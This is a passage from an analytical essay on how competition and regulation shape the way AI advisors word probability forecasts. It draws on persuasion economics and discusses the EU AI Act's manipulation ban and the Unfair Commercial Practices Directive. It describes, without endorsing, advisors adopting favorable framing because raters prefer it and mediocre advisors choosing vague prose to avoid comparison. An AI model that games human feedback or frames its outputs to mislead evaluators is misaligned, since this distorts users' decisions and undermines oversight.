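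If a second advisor gains whenever the evaluator does not invest, it can run further tests on the recommended investments, and any that then look slightly worse will fall below 60%. The first advisor then has to offer stronger proof for the good ones. Neither can stop until the evaluator knows everything, which raises the evaluator's average gain to 1 point. If both advisors gained from investments, neither would have a reason to expose the bad ones, so the second advisor would change nothing.

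*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition never leaves the receiver with strictly less information than collusion between the senders would, whatever the senders want, provided that each sender can add enough information on its own. Specifically, whatever the others reveal, each sender must be able to bring about any possible result that is more informative. If some sender can't, for example because only one sender has access to the relevant data, competition can leave the receiver with less information than collusion would.

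The theorem assumes a receiver who follows Bayes' rule. The investment example also works for an evaluator with a fixed distortion, as long as conclusive proof still persuades them. It partly holds under framing too, because wording that multiplies the evaluator's odds by 1.5 has no effect on someone who is already certain. But forecasting records are rarely conclusive. Rivals could reveal every relevant fact about an advisor and still leave the evaluator at 55%, where the wording still determines the decision, as in the earlier example.

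Competition may do more to make advisors word their forecasts alike. If two advisors make equally good forecasts and raters tend to prefer the one that names the favorite, each does better by naming the favorite, whatever the other does. Once both do, raters compare forecasts in the same format and neither advisor has an advantage. An advisor that words its own track record has a similar incentive to put every forecast in congruent form. The danger that one advisor gains from wording is greatest before both have adopted the same format, or when only one has learned what raters like.

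Regulators might want to speed this up by making formats easier to compare, but Piccione and Spiegler (2012) show in *Price Competition under Limited Comparability* how this can backfire. In their model, two firms sell the same product, and each chooses a price and a format for presenting it. Each customer starts at a random firm and switches only if they can compare the two offers and the other is cheaper.

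Suppose the product costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to every customer. Customers can compare two simple formats 60% of the time, two complex ones 20% of the time, and one of each 50% of the time. In the model's solution, firms use the simple format 75% of the time, mostly because low-priced firms want customers to compare, and the average price paid is 0.58. If a regulator then makes simple formats perfectly comparable, firms use them only 37.5% of the time, and the average price rises to 0.69. A firm with a mid-range price now loses more customers to cheaper rivals when both use the simple format, so it uses the complex one to make comparison harder. Banning the complex format as well would bring the price down to zero.

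For AI advisors, a forecasting error is roughly like a high price. A rule that made numerical forecasts easy to compare but still allowed vague prose could lead mediocre advisors to choose prose, which would make it harder for evaluators to notice better rivals. The analogy is loose because an advisor can't improve its accuracy as easily as a firm can cut its price. Also, unlike customers in the model, frame-sensitive evaluators misjudge some comparisons they are able to make. A common format therefore has an extra benefit for them, provided that the rule covers every advisor and specifies which outcome to name.

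### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. The ban applies only if the techniques are intended to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others.

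The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, violators have faced fines under the Act of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act left the ban in place.

True but favorable wording would rarely meet all of these conditions. An advisor that says "70% chance A wins" has given the user enough to work out the chance of a loss, so a court might well find no appreciable impairment. In one of Yeung's experiments, most people chose the worse forecaster, which gives a regulator some evidence of distortion. But that forecaster was only slightly worse, and relying on it would seldom cause significant harm. The regulator's case would be strongest if the stakes were high and the wording repeatedly hid warnings, for example if an advisor told investors there was an "80% chance of no crash" on its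 forty riskiest days. The regulator would still have to show that investors would have acted differently if they had read "20% chance of a crash".

The word "purposefully" may limit the ban less than it seems to. Under the Act's preamble, nobody has to intend the harm, and according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban can cover techniques a system learns without anyone intending it, including by gaming human feedback. The ban could therefore cover a wording habit that spread only because raters liked it, if the habit also met the tests of distortion and harm.

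Under the EU's older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business can mislead consumers through the overall presentation of information even if the information is factually correct. The presentation must be likely to deceive an average consumer about something such as a product's main characteristics, and to lead them to a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. Unlike the AI Act, the directive doesn't require significant harm. A company that advertised its advisor with a track record in congruent wording, next to a rival's forecasts in their original words, would therefore face more legal risk under the directive than under the AI Act.
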